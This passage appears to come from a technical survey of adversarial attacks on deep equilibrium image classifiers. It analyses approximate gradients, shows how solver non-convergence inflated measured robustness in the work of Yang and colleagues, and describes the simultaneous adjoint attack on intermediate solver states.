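The more general one is Theorem 1 of Geng and colleagues, who work with layers that are contractions in the state. Write P for the transpose of ∂f/∂θ. This matrix turns the adjoint state u into the gradient with respect to the weights, so the exact gradient is Pu, or $P(I-J)^{-\top}\nabla_z L$. An approximate gradient puts some other matrix A in place of $P(I-J)^{-\top}$. Let σ_max and σ_min be the largest and smallest singular values of P, which are the most and the least that P can stretch a vector. If

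$$\big\lVert A(I-J)^\top - P \big\rVert < \frac{\sigma_{\min}^2}{\sigma_{\max}},$$

then the approximate and the exact gradient have a positive inner product. The double bars denote the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. A positive inner product means an angle of less than 90 degrees, so a sufficiently small step along the approximate gradient raises the loss, and a step against it lowers the loss.

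The proof takes only a few lines, and the step that matters for attackers is easy to find in it. Call the matrix inside the bars E. Since $\nabla_z L = (I-J)^\top u$, the approximate gradient is $A(I-J)^\top u = (P+E)u$. Its inner product with the exact gradient Pu is

$$\lVert Pu\rVert^2 + (Eu)^\top Pu \;\ge\; \big(\sigma_{\min}^2 - \sigma_{\max}\lVert E\rVert\big)\lVert u\rVert^2,$$

and the condition makes the bracket positive. The inequality relies on P stretching the adjoint state u by at least σ_min, whatever u happens to be.

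Fung and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the one-step gradient. Their descent theorem has four assumptions:

1. The layer's output changes by at most a constant factor times any change in its inputs. For a fixed image the layer is also a contraction, which means that it multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some γ below 1.
2. The layer and the final classifier are continuously differentiable in the state and in the weights.
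3. The layer and the classifier have separate weights.
4. Let M be the matrix with two diagonal blocks, which hold the transposed derivatives of the classifier and of the layer with respect to their own weights. M has full column rank, so it sends no nonzero vector to zero, and the largest eigenvalue of MᵀM is at most 1/γ times the smallest.

Under these assumptions, a small step against the one-step gradient lowers the loss on the image unless the exact gradient is zero. A corollary extends this to inexact fixed points. If the solver's state is close enough to the fixed point, it still yields a descent direction. The corollary does not give the required distance, which depends on the weights and the image.

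The two theorems have almost the same condition. When an approximation replaces only the inverse, Geng and colleagues simplify their condition to one that depends on κ = σ_max/σ_min. For the one-step gradient, it becomes ‖J‖ < 1/κ². The eigenvalue ratio in Fung and colleagues' fourth assumption is the square of the same kind of ratio, so they also require κ² to be at most about 1/γ.

This condition is strict. With a contraction factor of 0.9, κ cannot exceed about 1.05, so the weight Jacobian must stretch all state directions almost equally. Adding terms relaxes the condition to $\lVert J^k\rVert < 1/\kappa^2$ for a Neumann sum of k undamped terms, but satisfying it can still take 44 terms if ‖J‖ is 0.9 and κ is 10. Fung and colleagues suggest that training works without enforcing their condition because the worst case is rare in practice and averaging over many samples helps. Only the first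 reason applies to an attacker working on one image.

### From weights to pixels

Geng and colleagues treat only the weight gradient, "without loss of generality". The formula for the input gradient has the same form, but the theorem's condition generally does not carry over to the input gradient.

For an attack on CIFAR-10, P is the transpose of ∂f/∂x, with 3,072 rows, one for each colour value in the image, and one column for each value in the state. If the state has more than 3,072 values, P has more columns than rows, so it sends some nonzero state vector to zero. The smallest factor by which P can stretch a state vector is therefore zero, which makes the right-hand side of the condition zero. A norm cannot be negative, so no approximation can meet the condition, however accurate it is. Counting only the nonzero singular values does not fix the proof, because the adjoint state u may lie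 wholly or partly in the directions that P sends to zero.

The state is much larger than the image in the models that researchers have attacked. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the SHINE experiments had 50,000 state values, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. The 10-million-parameter model that Yang and colleagues tested in 2022 keeps its state at four scales, with 32, 64, 128 and 256 channels. If the finest scale has the same resolution as the image and each later one halves it, as is usual in this design, the state has 61,440 values, 20 times as many as the image. If the finest scale were only 16 × 16, the state would still have 15,360.

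Fung and colleagues justify assuming full column rank for weights by noting that weights usually far outnumber state values. This is reasonable for a model with 10 million weights and 61,440 state values, but the same argument doesn't apply to pixels, which don't outnumber the state values.

A weaker result holds for inputs. The approximate input gradient is the exact one plus an error vector, and the two gradients have a positive inner product if the error vector is shorter than the exact gradient. For a contraction, Geng and colleagues prove that the Neumann sum and the unrolled gradient converge to the exact gradient as k grows. So at any image where the exact gradient isn't zero, a large enough k makes the inner product positive. But the k needed varies from image to image and has no general bound, because the exact gradient can be arbitrarily short compared with the adjoint state.

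### Two layers worked through

Small examples show how much an attacker can lose. Take a state with two values and an image with two pixels, and let

$$f(z;x) = Wz + x, \qquad L = c^\top z^*, \qquad c = (1,1).$$

The layer is linear, so J = W at every state. The exact input gradient is $(I-W)^{-\top}c$ and the one-step gradient is c. The loss is also linear in the image, so a sign step changes it by exactly the amount in the formula at the start of this section. P is the identity matrix, the most favourable case for the theorems.

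For the first layer, let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ -4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so plain iteration converges. The fixed point is $z_1^* = 2x_1$ and $z_2^* = 2x_2 - 16x_1$, and the loss is $-14x_1 + 2x_2$, so the exact gradient is $(-14, 2)$. The one-step gradient is $(1, 1)$ because it includes each pixel's direct effect on its own state value but omits the strong negative effect of the first state value on the second.

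An attacker with budget ε who follows the one-step gradient raises both pixels by ε. This changes the loss by −14ε + 2ε = −12ε, so the attack improves the model's prediction. With the exact gradient, the attacker would lower the first pixel and raise the second, increasing the loss by 16ε.

Neither theorem covers this layer. It shrinks disturbances in the long run, but a disturbance in the first value is about four times as large after one step, so the layer is not a contraction. Geng and colleagues note that their contraction assumption can be relaxed to eigenvalues below 1 in absolute value, which this layer satisfies. Their bound still fails for the one-step gradient, because it requires ‖W‖ to be less than 1 and here ‖W‖ is about 4.06. Adding a second Neumann term would repair the attack, because the two-term sum, (−2.5, 1.5), has the right signs. The theorem guarantees a positive inner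 product only from six terms on, which is more than this attack needs.

The second layer is a contraction, and both theorems' demands on the layer hold:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ -0.7 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lVert W \rVert \approx 0.96.$$

The exact gradient is now (−0.8, 2). Its inner product with the one-step gradient (1, 1) is 1.2, which is positive, as the theorem of Geng and colleagues guarantees. But the one-step gradient has the wrong sign in the first coordinate, so the one-step attack gains only 1.2ε, compared with 2.8ε for the best attack.

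| Estimate | Input gradient | Cosine with exact | Gain from a sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | (1.00, 1.00) | 0.39 | 1.2ε |
| 2 terms | (0.80, 1.50) | 0.64 | 1.2ε |
| 3 terms | (0.35, 1.75) | 0.84 | 1.2ε |
| 5 terms, λ = 0.5 | (0.50, 1.53) | 0.77 | 1.2ε |
| 4 terms | (−0.05, 1.88) | 0.94 | 2.8ε |
| Exact | (−0.80, 2.00) | 1.00 | 2.8ε |

The cosine similarity rises from 0.39 to 0.84, but the attack doesn't improve because the first sign stays wrong. The fourth term corrects that sign and makes the attack perfect. Yang and colleagues used k = 5 and λ = 0.5 for their unrolled gradients, which are the same as Neumann gradients in a linear layer. With λ = 0.5, the sum needs nine terms here, so five are not enough.

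A sign step can lower the loss even when the exact and approximate gradients have a positive inner product. With the same contraction and a loss that gives the first state value less weight, c = (0.1, 1), the exact gradient is (−2.6, 2) and the one-step gradient is (0.1, 1). Their inner product is 1.74 and their cosine similarity is 0.53, so a small step along the one-step gradient would raise the loss. PGD instead steps along its signs, (1, 1), which gives the small first entry as much weight as the second, and the loss falls by 0.6ε.

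This layer also shows that the guarantee does not extend to pixels. Suppose c = (1, 1) again, but the image has only one pixel, which feeds only the first state value. The state now has more dimensions than the image. The exact gradient is −0.8 and the one-step gradient is +1, so they point in opposite directions even though the layer is a contraction.

Function error can reverse the ranking of the estimates. Suppose the deployed model runs this second layer, with both pixels, for only three plain steps from zero. It then classifies the state $(I + W + W^2)x$, and the true gradient of the deployed loss is (0.35, 1.75), the same as the three-term sum in the table. The exact gradient is taken at a fixed point that this model never reaches, and its first component now has the wrong sign. A sign step along the exact gradient raises the loss by 1.4ε, while one along the one-step gradient raises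 it by the maximum of 2.1ε.

Because PGD repeats its step, it can correct gradient errors that change from one step to the next: a pixel that moves the wrong way can move back. In a linear layer, the estimate and its errors are the same at every step, so the attack moves to the wrong corner of the perturbation budget and stays there. Real layers lie between these cases, and an attacker should worry about errors that the approximation makes consistently across nearby images.

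### How close are the approximations in practice?

The two-pixel examples above are built to go wrong, but across the 3,072 colour values of an image, errors in the gradient may partly cancel. Suppose that, across the colour values, the exact and approximate entries follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and correlation ρ. A sign step then achieves, on average, a fraction ρ of the largest possible gain. Since ρ is roughly the cosine similarity between the two gradients, an estimate with a cosine of 0.5 still makes about half the possible progress at each step. This may be why slightly wrong gradients so often suffice for attackers. The assumption fails when the errors are concentrated on the entries that matter most, as in the two-pixel examples.

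Geng and colleagues measured cosine similarities in two settings in 2021. Their synthetic test is closer to an attack because it uses an input gradient. It used a single random layer that adds a 128-value input to a 128-value state and then transforms the sum. With a contraction factor of 0.9, 100 plain iterations found the fixed point almost exactly. They computed the exact gradient twice, once by differentiating through all the iterations and once by implicit differentiation with 20 backward Broyden steps. The two results had a cosine similarity above 0.9999. The forward and function errors were therefore negligible, and the remaining difference between the phantom and exact gradients was backward error.

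This setting is favorable in two ways that a trained layer need not share. The input has as many values as the state, and the weight matrix is symmetric. Symmetry means that any two state values affect each other equally strongly, whereas in both worked examples the influence runs one way only.

They also made the synthetic layer harder to solve, with contraction factors of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. In the badly conditioned cases, the backward Broyden solver diverged. Its cosine similarity with the exact gradient oscillated instead of rising, and the length of its solution tended to explode, while the phantom gradient kept a moderate length. More backward steps therefore do not necessarily give a better direction. The results for the hardest cases deserve some caution, because they again used 100 forward iterations. With a factor of 0.9999, the contraction property guarantees only that 100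 iterations remove 1% of the distance to the fixed point, so the forward state may itself have been far off.

The second test used a real model, a multiscale DEQ with 170,000 parameters, as it trained on CIFAR-10 with the exact gradient. The phantom gradients kept a considerable positive cosine similarity with the exact gradient throughout, though it declined slightly as training went on. Geng and colleagues conclude that phantom gradients are ascent directions in real training. This is good evidence for using them in training, but only indirect evidence for an attacker, because the model was small and had no adversarial training, and a positive cosine doesn't show whether the signs match at the important pixels.

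### More backward steps, or a different gradient?

The most direct evidence comes from attacking the same trained model with different gradients and comparing its accuracy under each attack. Yang and colleagues did this in 2022 with their 10-million-parameter classifier, which they had trained adversarially using the unrolled phantom gradient in the (8/7) setting. Its forward solver converged reasonably well, with a relative error of 0.04 at the final state. The model classified 78.03% of images correctly when they were clean and 48.03% under PGD-10 with the exact gradient, taken at the final state.

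They then tested whether the limit of seven backward steps weakened the attack. They ran the attack with the estimate from each of the seven steps, and also raised the limit to as many as 20. Estimates from fewer steps gave weaker attacks, as expected from backward error. Raising the limit from 7 to 20 steps reduced accuracy by about 1 point.

Replacing the exact gradient with the unrolled one (five steps, λ = 0.5) had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy from 48.03% to 42.67%. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this 5.36-point drop, because both attacks ran on the same model and sampling error at this accuracy is about half a point on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The attack with the nominally exact gradient missed adversarial examples that the nominally approximate one found.

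The result varied across models. Yang and colleagues also trained models adversarially with the exact gradient and gave them enough solver steps to avoid the convergence failure covered in the next section. All figures below are accuracies under ready-made PGD-10 from 2022.

| Model | Attack with exact gradient (%) | Attack with unrolled gradient (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling-trained (8/7) | 48.03 | 42.67 | 5.36 |
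| Exact-trained (18/20) | 39.92 | 40.00 | −0.08 |
| Exact-trained (30/30) | 41.51 | 37.12 | 4.39 |
| Exact-trained (50/50) | 37.29 | 36.70 | 0.59 |

The unrolled gradient gave a clearly stronger attack on two models and made no real difference on the other two. The gap does not shrink steadily as the solvers get more steps, so the step limit alone cannot explain it. Each row comes from a single training run, and another run with the same settings might give different results.

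The experiments measured accuracy, not errors, so any explanation of why the unrolled gradient did better on the (8/7) model is an inference. Forward error is one possible cause. The largest eigenvalue of this model's J stayed close to 1 or below it during training, and a relative residual of 0.04 can be a large forward error when the eigenvalue is close to 1. If the relevant eigenvalue were 0.95 and the layer roughly linear, that residual would leave the state as much as 80% of its own size away from the fixed point. The exact gradient would then use derivatives taken far from the fixed point, while the unrolled gradient first moves the state closer to it.

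Function error is another possible explanation. In the implementation that Yang and colleagues used, the unrolling-trained model runs its unrolled steps after the eighth Broyden step and treats the result as a ninth state. The unrolled gradient differentiates this kind of computation, except that it holds the eighth state constant. The exact gradient instead describes an equilibrium that the model only approximates.

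The experiment with 20 steps does not rule out backward error. The gain of about 1 point shows that extra Broyden steps did not help much, but the backward solve may still not have converged. If the backward system was badly conditioned, extra steps may not have brought the estimate much closer to the right direction. In the badly conditioned synthetic tests of Geng and colleagues, the backward solver diverged.

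Yang and colleagues used the unrolled gradient both to generate this model's training attacks and to choose which saved version of the model to keep, so unfamiliarity with the unrolled attack does not explain why the model was weaker against it. Unfamiliarity remains a possible explanation for the exact-trained (30/30) model, which was trained on exact-gradient attacks.

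## Why did models that missed their fixed point look robust?

Every adversarially trained model compared above had a solver that got reasonably close to a fixed point. In the same 2022 study, Yang and colleagues trained a model whose solver did not, and by the usual test it looked about twice as robust as the others. It had the same 10-million-parameter design, and they trained it on CIFAR-10 with the exact gradient and the (8/7) setting.

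| Attack on the exact-trained (8/7) model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24 |
| PGD-10, exact gradient | 79.97 |
| PGD-1000, exact gradient | 80.10 |
| PGD-10, unrolled gradient | 37.07 |
| PGD-1000, unrolled gradient | 36.39 |
| SQUARE, no gradient | 5.95 |

Eight solver steps were a sensible choice. Yang and colleagues took most of their training settings from *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2021), which adds a penalty on the size of J to the training loss. With that penalty, a DEQ of this size reached 93.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six steps. Without it, the model needed 17 steps to reach 93.6%, and reached only 89.1% when stopped after six. These models were trained normally, though, and adversarial training turned out to make different demands on the solver.

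### An attack that improved the predictions

An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so a competent attack cannot raise accuracy above its clean value. PGD-10 with the exact gradient raised it by 1.73 points, a net gain of 173 correct answers on 10,000 test images. A gradient with purely random errors would push pixels in random directions and should leave accuracy about the same. The rise suggests that on some images the gradient pointed toward lower loss.

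Other networks had shown the same symptom. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported that ImageNet models trained on a one-step sign attack could classify attacked images better than clean ones. It called the effect label leaking, because the attack computes its step from the true label, and recommended one-step attacks that don't use that label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) saw the effect even when the attacker did not use the true label, and proposed a different cause. For a range of small perturbations, a correlation between gradients turned slightly negative, so a step along the clean image's gradient lowered the loss. Either cause could explain the DEQ's behaviour. It may have learned to recognise patterns in the exact-gradient images it was trained on, or the exact gradient may have had the wrong sign at many pixels.

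Running the attack for longer did not expose the problem. Evaluators often add steps to check that an attack has converged, and Athalye and colleagues ran their own attacks for between 100 and 10,000 steps to do so. Here, a hundred times as many steps moved accuracy only from 79.97% to 80.10%, which would normally suggest that the attack had converged. But this check only detects an attack that stopped too soon, not one whose gradient leads to the wrong corner of the set of allowed perturbations.

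SQUARE, which uses only the model's scores, left 5.95% accuracy. So the model classified at least 72% of the test images correctly when clean but could be made to misclassify them with a small change. PGD with the exact gradient had access to the weights but missed nearly all of these images. SQUARE beat it by 74 points, and a black-box attack beating a white-box one is the second warning sign that Athalye and colleagues listed. The unrolled gradient was much better than the exact one but still overstated robustness by 31 points. Even 5.95% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since it comes from a single attack.

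*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) repeats a common version of the worry, that earlier studies may have met gradient obfuscation because they attacked equilibrium models with approximate gradients. In this model, however, the gradient called exact failed worst.

### What the solver returned

Yang and colleagues measured the relative error at every solver state of this model. They report that all the values are above 0.75 in the main text, but above 1.0 in the caption of an appendix figure for the same model and solver setting. Both bounds can be true, but a paper would not normally give both for one set of measurements. One may be a mistake, or they may come from different runs.

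Either value means that the solver failed. The solver starts from z = 0, where the relative error is

$$\frac{\lVert f(0;x) - 0\rVert}{\lVert f(0;x)\rVert} = 1$$

for any layer whose output there isn't zero. After eight Broyden steps, then, the state was by this measure little or no closer to equilibrium than where it began. The failure was not peculiar to one model size either. Yang and colleagues report errors above 1.0 for an exact-trained (8/7) model with 48 million parameters.

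Implicit differentiation relies on the two sides of z* = f(z*; x) staying equal as the input changes. Let ẑ be the state that the solver actually returns, and r = f(ẑ; x) − ẑ its residual. What holds for ẑ is ẑ = f(ẑ; x) − r, and differentiating that gives

$$(I-J)\,d\hat z = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,dx - dr.$$

The exact gradient leaves out dr, the change in the residual r. If the solver converges for every nearby image, r stays close to zero and so, in practice, does the omitted term. When the residual is three-quarters as large as the layer's output, there is no reason to expect its change to be small. In the earlier example f(z; x) = x + z²/4, stopped after one plain step at x = 0.75, the residual is x²/4, with slope 0.375, and J is also 0.375. Including the residual gives (1 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 1, the deployed model's true slope, while leaving it out gives 1.6.

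In that example the error changes only the length of the gradient, but with stronger feedback it can reverse the sign. If f(z; x) = 4z + x, eight plain steps from zero give a state of 21,845x, with a relative error just over 0.75. The deployed state rises steeply with x, but the exact gradient describes the fixed point at −x/3, so it gives a slope of −1/3 even if the backward solver converges. If the loss rises with the state, an attacker who follows this gradient lowers the loss at every step. Five damped unrolled steps from the last state give a slope of about +32, which is far too small but has the correct sign for PGD.

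This layer is an oversimplified example, since Broyden's method would find its fixed point in two steps. Large eigenvalues cause problems when the solver also stops before it converges.

The model could still classify 78% of clean images because its classifier had trained on whatever state the solver returned. In the implementation that Yang and colleagues used, an exact-trained model applies the layer once more after the eighth Broyden step. The model is therefore a fixed-depth network with an unusual update rule, and its output is a well-defined function of the image. SQUARE attacked that function, while PGD with the exact gradient attacked an equilibrium that the model never reached.

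### How training can reward a broken solver

In adversarial training, PGD only approximates the worst image within the budget, and it does so with a gradient taken from the very model in training. Writing δ̂ for the change that PGD finds and δ for any change within the budget,

$$L(x+\hat\delta) \;=\; \max_{\delta} L(x+\delta) \;-\; \Big(\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta) - L(x+\hat\delta)\Big).$$

The bracketed term is the attack's shortfall, the gap between the worst-case loss and the loss the attack reaches. Training loss can fall because the worst-case loss falls or because the shortfall grows, and the loss curve looks the same either way. In a DEQ, the shortfall can easily grow when the solver fails. As the fixed point gets harder to reach, the gradient becomes less accurate, the attack produces easier training images, and the loss goes down.

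*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and Papernot, 2017) found this kind of outcome in ordinary networks trained on one-step attacks. Training converged to a degenerate minimum where the loss curved so sharply around each image that the attack's linear approximation was useless. The networks had learned to make the attack produce weak perturbations instead of learning to resist strong ones, and they stayed vulnerable to perturbations made for other, undefended models. Yang and colleagues also cite a closer parallel to DEQs in neural ODEs, which compute their output with a numerical differential equation solver. A loose error tolerance in the solver allowed gradients to become uninformative after adversarial training.

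The closest look at this process in DEQs comes from Yang and colleagues, who tracked two models during training. For each saved checkpoint, they plotted accuracy under PGD-10 next to the spectral radius of J (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues), averaged over a development set. One was an exact-trained (8/7) model with a Jacobian penalty eight times the usual weight. From about the 65th of roughly a hundred checkpoints, its spectral radius rose far above 1, yet its accuracy under PGD-10 reached more than 60%, which Yang and colleagues call a false positive. The other was an unrolling-trained (8/7) model with the usual penalty, and its spectral radius stayed around 1 or below.

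The claim that adversarial training rewarded the first model for its broken solver is an inference. The traces show that high measured robustness and a very large spectral radius occurred together, but not how strong the training attacks were or which change came first. The weight update also normally treats the PGD perturbation as a constant, so no term in it pushes directly towards a useless gradient. Any reward would have to be indirect, with later updates pushing less against weights that happened to weaken the attack.

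Solvers can also fail without any adversary. In a 2021 paper that used normal training, Bai and colleagues warned that a hard step limit was risky, because the solver may stop far from the fixed point and pass noisy gradients to the backward pass. When they allowed an unpenalised language model only 16 solver steps in training, its spectral radius exploded early on, and its perplexity, a measure of error, exploded shortly afterwards. A broken solver soon worsens a model's measured performance in normal training, but in adversarial training with a ready-made attack it can improve measured robustness.

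As with the unrolling-trained model, Yang and colleagues selected the checkpoint that did best on the development set under off-the-shelf PGD-10, using the training gradient. If some checkpoints have broken solvers and inflated scores, this rule will pick one of them. Some of the 79.97% may therefore come from the selection rule rather than from training. Yang and colleagues leave testing other checkpoints under stronger attacks to future work.

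A cleaner test would keep the exact gradient for the weight updates and the (8/7) limits, but take the training attacks from another source, such as SQUARE or a different network. Tramèr and colleagues similarly added perturbations from other models to the training set of ordinary networks, and their ImageNet models became strongly robust to black-box attacks. If a DEQ's solver still broke down under such training, the weak-attack explanation would be much less plausible.

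### Giving the solvers more steps

Yang and colleagues tried three repairs. The most direct was to raise both step limits during training.

| Model | Clean (%) | PGD-10, exact (%) | PGD-10, unrolled (%) | Training speed (images/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-trained (8/7) | 78.24 | 79.97 | 37.07 | 28.3 |
| Exact-trained (18/20) | 73.16 | 39.92 | 40.00 | 22.3 |
| Exact-trained (30/30) | 81.17 | 41.51 | 37.12 | 7.6 |
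| Exact-trained (50/50) | 73.51 | 37.29 | 36.70 | 5.3 |
| Unrolling-trained (8/7) | 78.03 | 48.03 | 42.67 | 35.4 |

With 18 forward and 20 backward steps, the solver converged again, and it may not have needed all 18. Accuracy under the exact-gradient attack dropped from 79.97% to 39.92%. The longer solves slowed training by only about a fifth. Using 50 steps each way cut training speed to less than a fifth of the original and did not improve robustness. Clean accuracy rose and then fell across the three longer settings, and each was run only once, so the differences among them may be mostly noise.

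Under attack with the unrolled gradient, the broken model has 37.07% accuracy, practically the same as the (30/30) model at 37.12% and the (50/50) model at 36.70%. An evaluator who distrusted the exact gradient and relied only on the unrolled one would have judged all three equally robust. Only SQUARE revealed the difference. Against the (18/20) model, SQUARE left 47.20% accuracy, seven points more than PGD did, as one expects when gradients work.

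### Penalising the Jacobian harder

The second repair kept the (8/7) limits and raised the weight γ of the Jacobian penalty. Bai and colleagues define the penalty as

$$\gamma\,\frac{\lVert \epsilon^\top J\rVert^2}{d},$$

where ε is a random vector of independent standard normal values and d is the number of values in the state. On average, the squared length of εᵀJ equals the sum of all squared entries of J, and the square root of that sum is an upper bound on the spectral radius. A single random vector per image was enough in their experiments, because batches were large, and it costs about as much as one extra backward solver step.

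Yang and colleagues tried six weights, starting from the usual 0.4. PGD-10 uses the exact gradient in every row of this table except the last, which uses the unrolled gradient.

| Model | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | SQUARE (%) | PGD-10 minus SQUARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (8/7), γ = 0.4 | 78.24 | 79.97 | 5.95 | 74.02 |
| Exact (8/7), γ = 0.8 | 82.27 | 71.00 | 10.00 | 61.00 |
| Exact (8/7), γ = 1.2 | 80.64 | 48.71 | 32.54 | 16.17 |
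| Exact (8/7), γ = 1.6 | 78.82 | 62.23 | 23.85 | 38.38 |
| Exact (8/7), γ = 2.0 | 67.34 | 61.77 | 4.21 | 57.56 |
| Exact (8/7), γ = 3.2 | 66.70 | 65.22 | 2.72 | 62.50 |
| Exact (18/20), γ = 0.4 | 73.16 | 39.92 | 47.20 | −7.28 |
| Unrolling (8/7), γ = 0.4 | 78.03 | 42.67 | 45.34 | −2.67 |

None of the penalty weights γ restored convergence. Relative errors stayed above 0.6 in all six exact-trained (8/7) runs, and SQUARE beat PGD in each of them. The gap between the two attacks shrank up to γ = 1.2 and then widened again, and the two strongest penalties also lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points. Each setting was run only once, so the exact γ at which the gap was smallest is not reliable.

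The run with γ = 1.2 is the most likely to mislead a reader. Another run's 79.97% accuracy under attack is clearly implausible because it exceeds that run's clean accuracy of 78.24%. But with 80.64% clean accuracy and 48.71% under PGD-10, the γ = 1.2 run looks like a decent adversarially trained model, slightly ahead of the unrolling-trained one, which kept 48.03% under the exact-gradient attack. The SQUARE attack cuts the γ = 1.2 model's accuracy to 32.54%.

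The form of the penalty may explain why a large weight didn't keep the spectral radius small. The penalty is divided by d, so it controls an average over all state directions, and a large eigenvalue in one direction hardly changes that average. If the state has 61,440 values, as estimated earlier for this model, a single eigenvalue of 5 can add as little as 25/61,440, or about 0.0004. Multiplied by a weight of 3.2, this is about 0.0013, and the classification loss is normally hundreds of times larger. It may also have mattered that the penalty applies to J at the state the solver returns, which in these runs was nowhere near a fixed point, and that it stops at epoch 90 of 150 in the training settings Yang and colleagues list. Their trace counts checkpoints, not epochs, so it is hard to tell whether the spectral radius rose sharply before or after the penalty stopped.

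Bai and colleagues cautioned that the penalty alleviates the growing instability but does not fundamentally solve it. In their tests with six solver steps, the best of three weights was 0.6, and accuracy was slightly lower at 1.2. *Mutual Equilibrium* (2026), which trains equilibrium models on multimodal data, instead penalises the estimated Jacobian norm only when it rises above or falls below a chosen range.

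### Training with the unrolled gradient

The third repair was to use the unrolled phantom gradient for both the training attacks and the weight updates. With the same (8/7) limits and the usual penalty, the relative error fell steadily along the solver's path, ending at 0.04. This model was also the fastest to train, at 35.4 images per second, and the most robust in the comparison under PGD-10 with the unrolled gradient. Yang and colleagues connect the result to Geng and colleagues' suggestion that unrolling implicitly regularises J, and the flat spectral-radius trace is consistent with that suggestion.

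It is less clear which of the two changes was responsible. The unrolled gradient gives stronger attacks on a model whose solver is drifting, so the training images stay hard and the model gains no advantage from a broken solver. It also changes the weight updates, which now pass through five real applications of the layer and may keep J under control regardless of the attack. Yang and colleagues made both changes at once. Training with the unrolled gradient in only the attacks or only the weight updates would distinguish these explanations.

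SQUARE was weaker than PGD against both the unrolling-trained model and the (18/20) model, so they no longer show the black-box warning sign. That alone doesn't rule out gradient obfuscation. Popovic and colleagues found that Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise, showed none of the five signs but still failed against an attack that averaged its gradients over the noise. In the two repaired DEQs, Yang and colleagues found that some intermediate states were more robust to the ready-made attack than the final state, which they attribute to gradient obfuscation that convergence had not removed.

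## How do attacks target the solver's intermediate states?

Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked adversarially trained DEQs with ready-made PGD-10, using the unrolled gradient. In every model they tested, at least one intermediate state was more accurate under attack than the final state, an effect they call *robustness accumulation*. With eight solver steps, the most robust state was the third in their 10-million-parameter model trained with unrolling and the fourth in the one trained with the exact gradient.

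A defender can stop the solver at an intermediate state $z_3$ and predict from that state. To test such a model fairly, an attacker needs a gradient that targets $z_3$, and Yang and colleagues proposed two ways to estimate one.

### Why the ready-made gradient skips the solver's path

Both ready-made gradients are computed from the final state $z_N$. The exact gradient solves the adjoint system at $z_N$, and the unrolled phantom gradient stops backpropagating when it reaches $z_N$. An attacker would therefore get the same gradient from two solvers that reached the same final state through different intermediate states.

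At a true fixed point this is correct, because the fixed point doesn't depend on the route. But $z_3$ does. It is a function of the image defined by three particular solver steps, and it responds to the pixels in its own way. Take the earlier example f(z; x) = x + z²/4 and run Broyden's method from zero. The first two states are

$$z_1 = x, \qquad z_2 = \frac{4x}{4-x}.$$

At x = 0.75, their slopes with respect to x are 1 and about 1.51, while the fixed point has a slope of 2. These differences affect only the gradient's length, which PGD does not use. With more pixels, the signs of the gradient's components can also differ. In the two-pixel contraction from the section on misleading gradients, the gradient of the loss was (0.35, 1.75) after three plain steps and (−0.8, 2) at the fixed point.

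### The simultaneous adjoint

Neural ODE researchers compute gradients by solving a second differential equation, called the adjoint. Yang and colleagues adapted this idea to DEQs in a method they call the *simultaneous adjoint*, which runs the adjoint solve alongside the forward solve instead of after it.

Let $H_n$ be Broyden's estimate, after n steps, of the inverse of J − I, and let $J_n$ be the layer's Jacobian at $z_n$. The attacker starts from $z_0 = 0$, $u_0 = 0$ and $H_0 = -I$, and repeats four operations for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

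1. Compute the state's residual $g_n = f(z_n; x) - z_n$ and take the usual Broyden step, $z_{n+1} = z_n - H_n g_n$. (The solver may also scale this step.)
2. Compute the residual of the adjoint equation at the current state, $v_n = J_n^\top u_n + \nabla_z L(z_n) - u_n$. It is zero if $u_n$ solves the adjoint system at $z_n$.
3. Update the adjoint state with the same inverse estimate and a step size β: $u_{n+1} = u_n - \beta H_n^\top v_n$.
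4. Correct the inverse estimate. With $\Delta z = z_{n+1} - z_n$ and $\Delta g = g_{n+1} - g_n$,

$$H_{n+1} = H_n + \frac{(\Delta z - H_n \Delta g)\,\Delta z^\top H_n}{\Delta z^\top H_n \Delta g}.$$

At any step the attacker can turn the adjoint state into an estimated input gradient,

$$\tilde\nabla_n = \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big|_{z_n}\Big)^{\!\top} u_n.$$

The forward and adjoint solves can use the same inverse estimate because both systems involve the matrix J − I, transposed in the adjoint. For f(z; x) = 0.5z + x with x = 1, β = 1 and the state itself as the loss, the state and the adjoint state both go 0, 1, 2. After two steps the attacker has the fixed point and its exact gradient.

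The formula that Yang and colleagues print for the third operation has $H_n$ without the transpose. Their convergence proof uses a barred version of the matrix, which fits a transpose, but they don't explain the bar. Omitting the transpose makes a large difference when one state value influences another but not the reverse. In the earlier two-pixel layer with W = (0.5, 0; −4, 0.5), the exact gradient is (−14, 2). If H is the exact inverse, one update from zero with β = 1 gives this gradient with the transpose but (2, −14) without it, so both signs are wrong. Reimplementations of the attack should use the transpose.

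The adjoint lags one step behind the state, since $u_{n+1}$ is the first adjoint state that includes the loss gradient at $z_n$. The first adjoint state, $u_1$, is β times the loss gradient at $z_0 = 0$, which is the same for every image with the same label. Yang and colleagues attacked every state of their unrolling-trained model with every adjoint state and found that $u_{n+1}$ always did the most damage to $z_n$. They take this as evidence that the adjoint follows the forward pass. In their exact-trained model, whose solver had not converged, the last adjoint state, $u_8$, was the strongest against both the early and the final state.

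### Does the adjoint state converge?

Yang and colleagues argue that $u_n$ approaches u, the exact adjoint state at the fixed point, if 0 < β < 1 and two assumptions hold:

1. The matrix J − I is invertible at every state and for every image.
2. The inverse estimate is never too far off. Writing $E_n = I - H_n^\top (J_n - I)^\top$ for its error, they assume $\lVert E_n \rVert \le 1 - \eta$ for some fixed η > 0.

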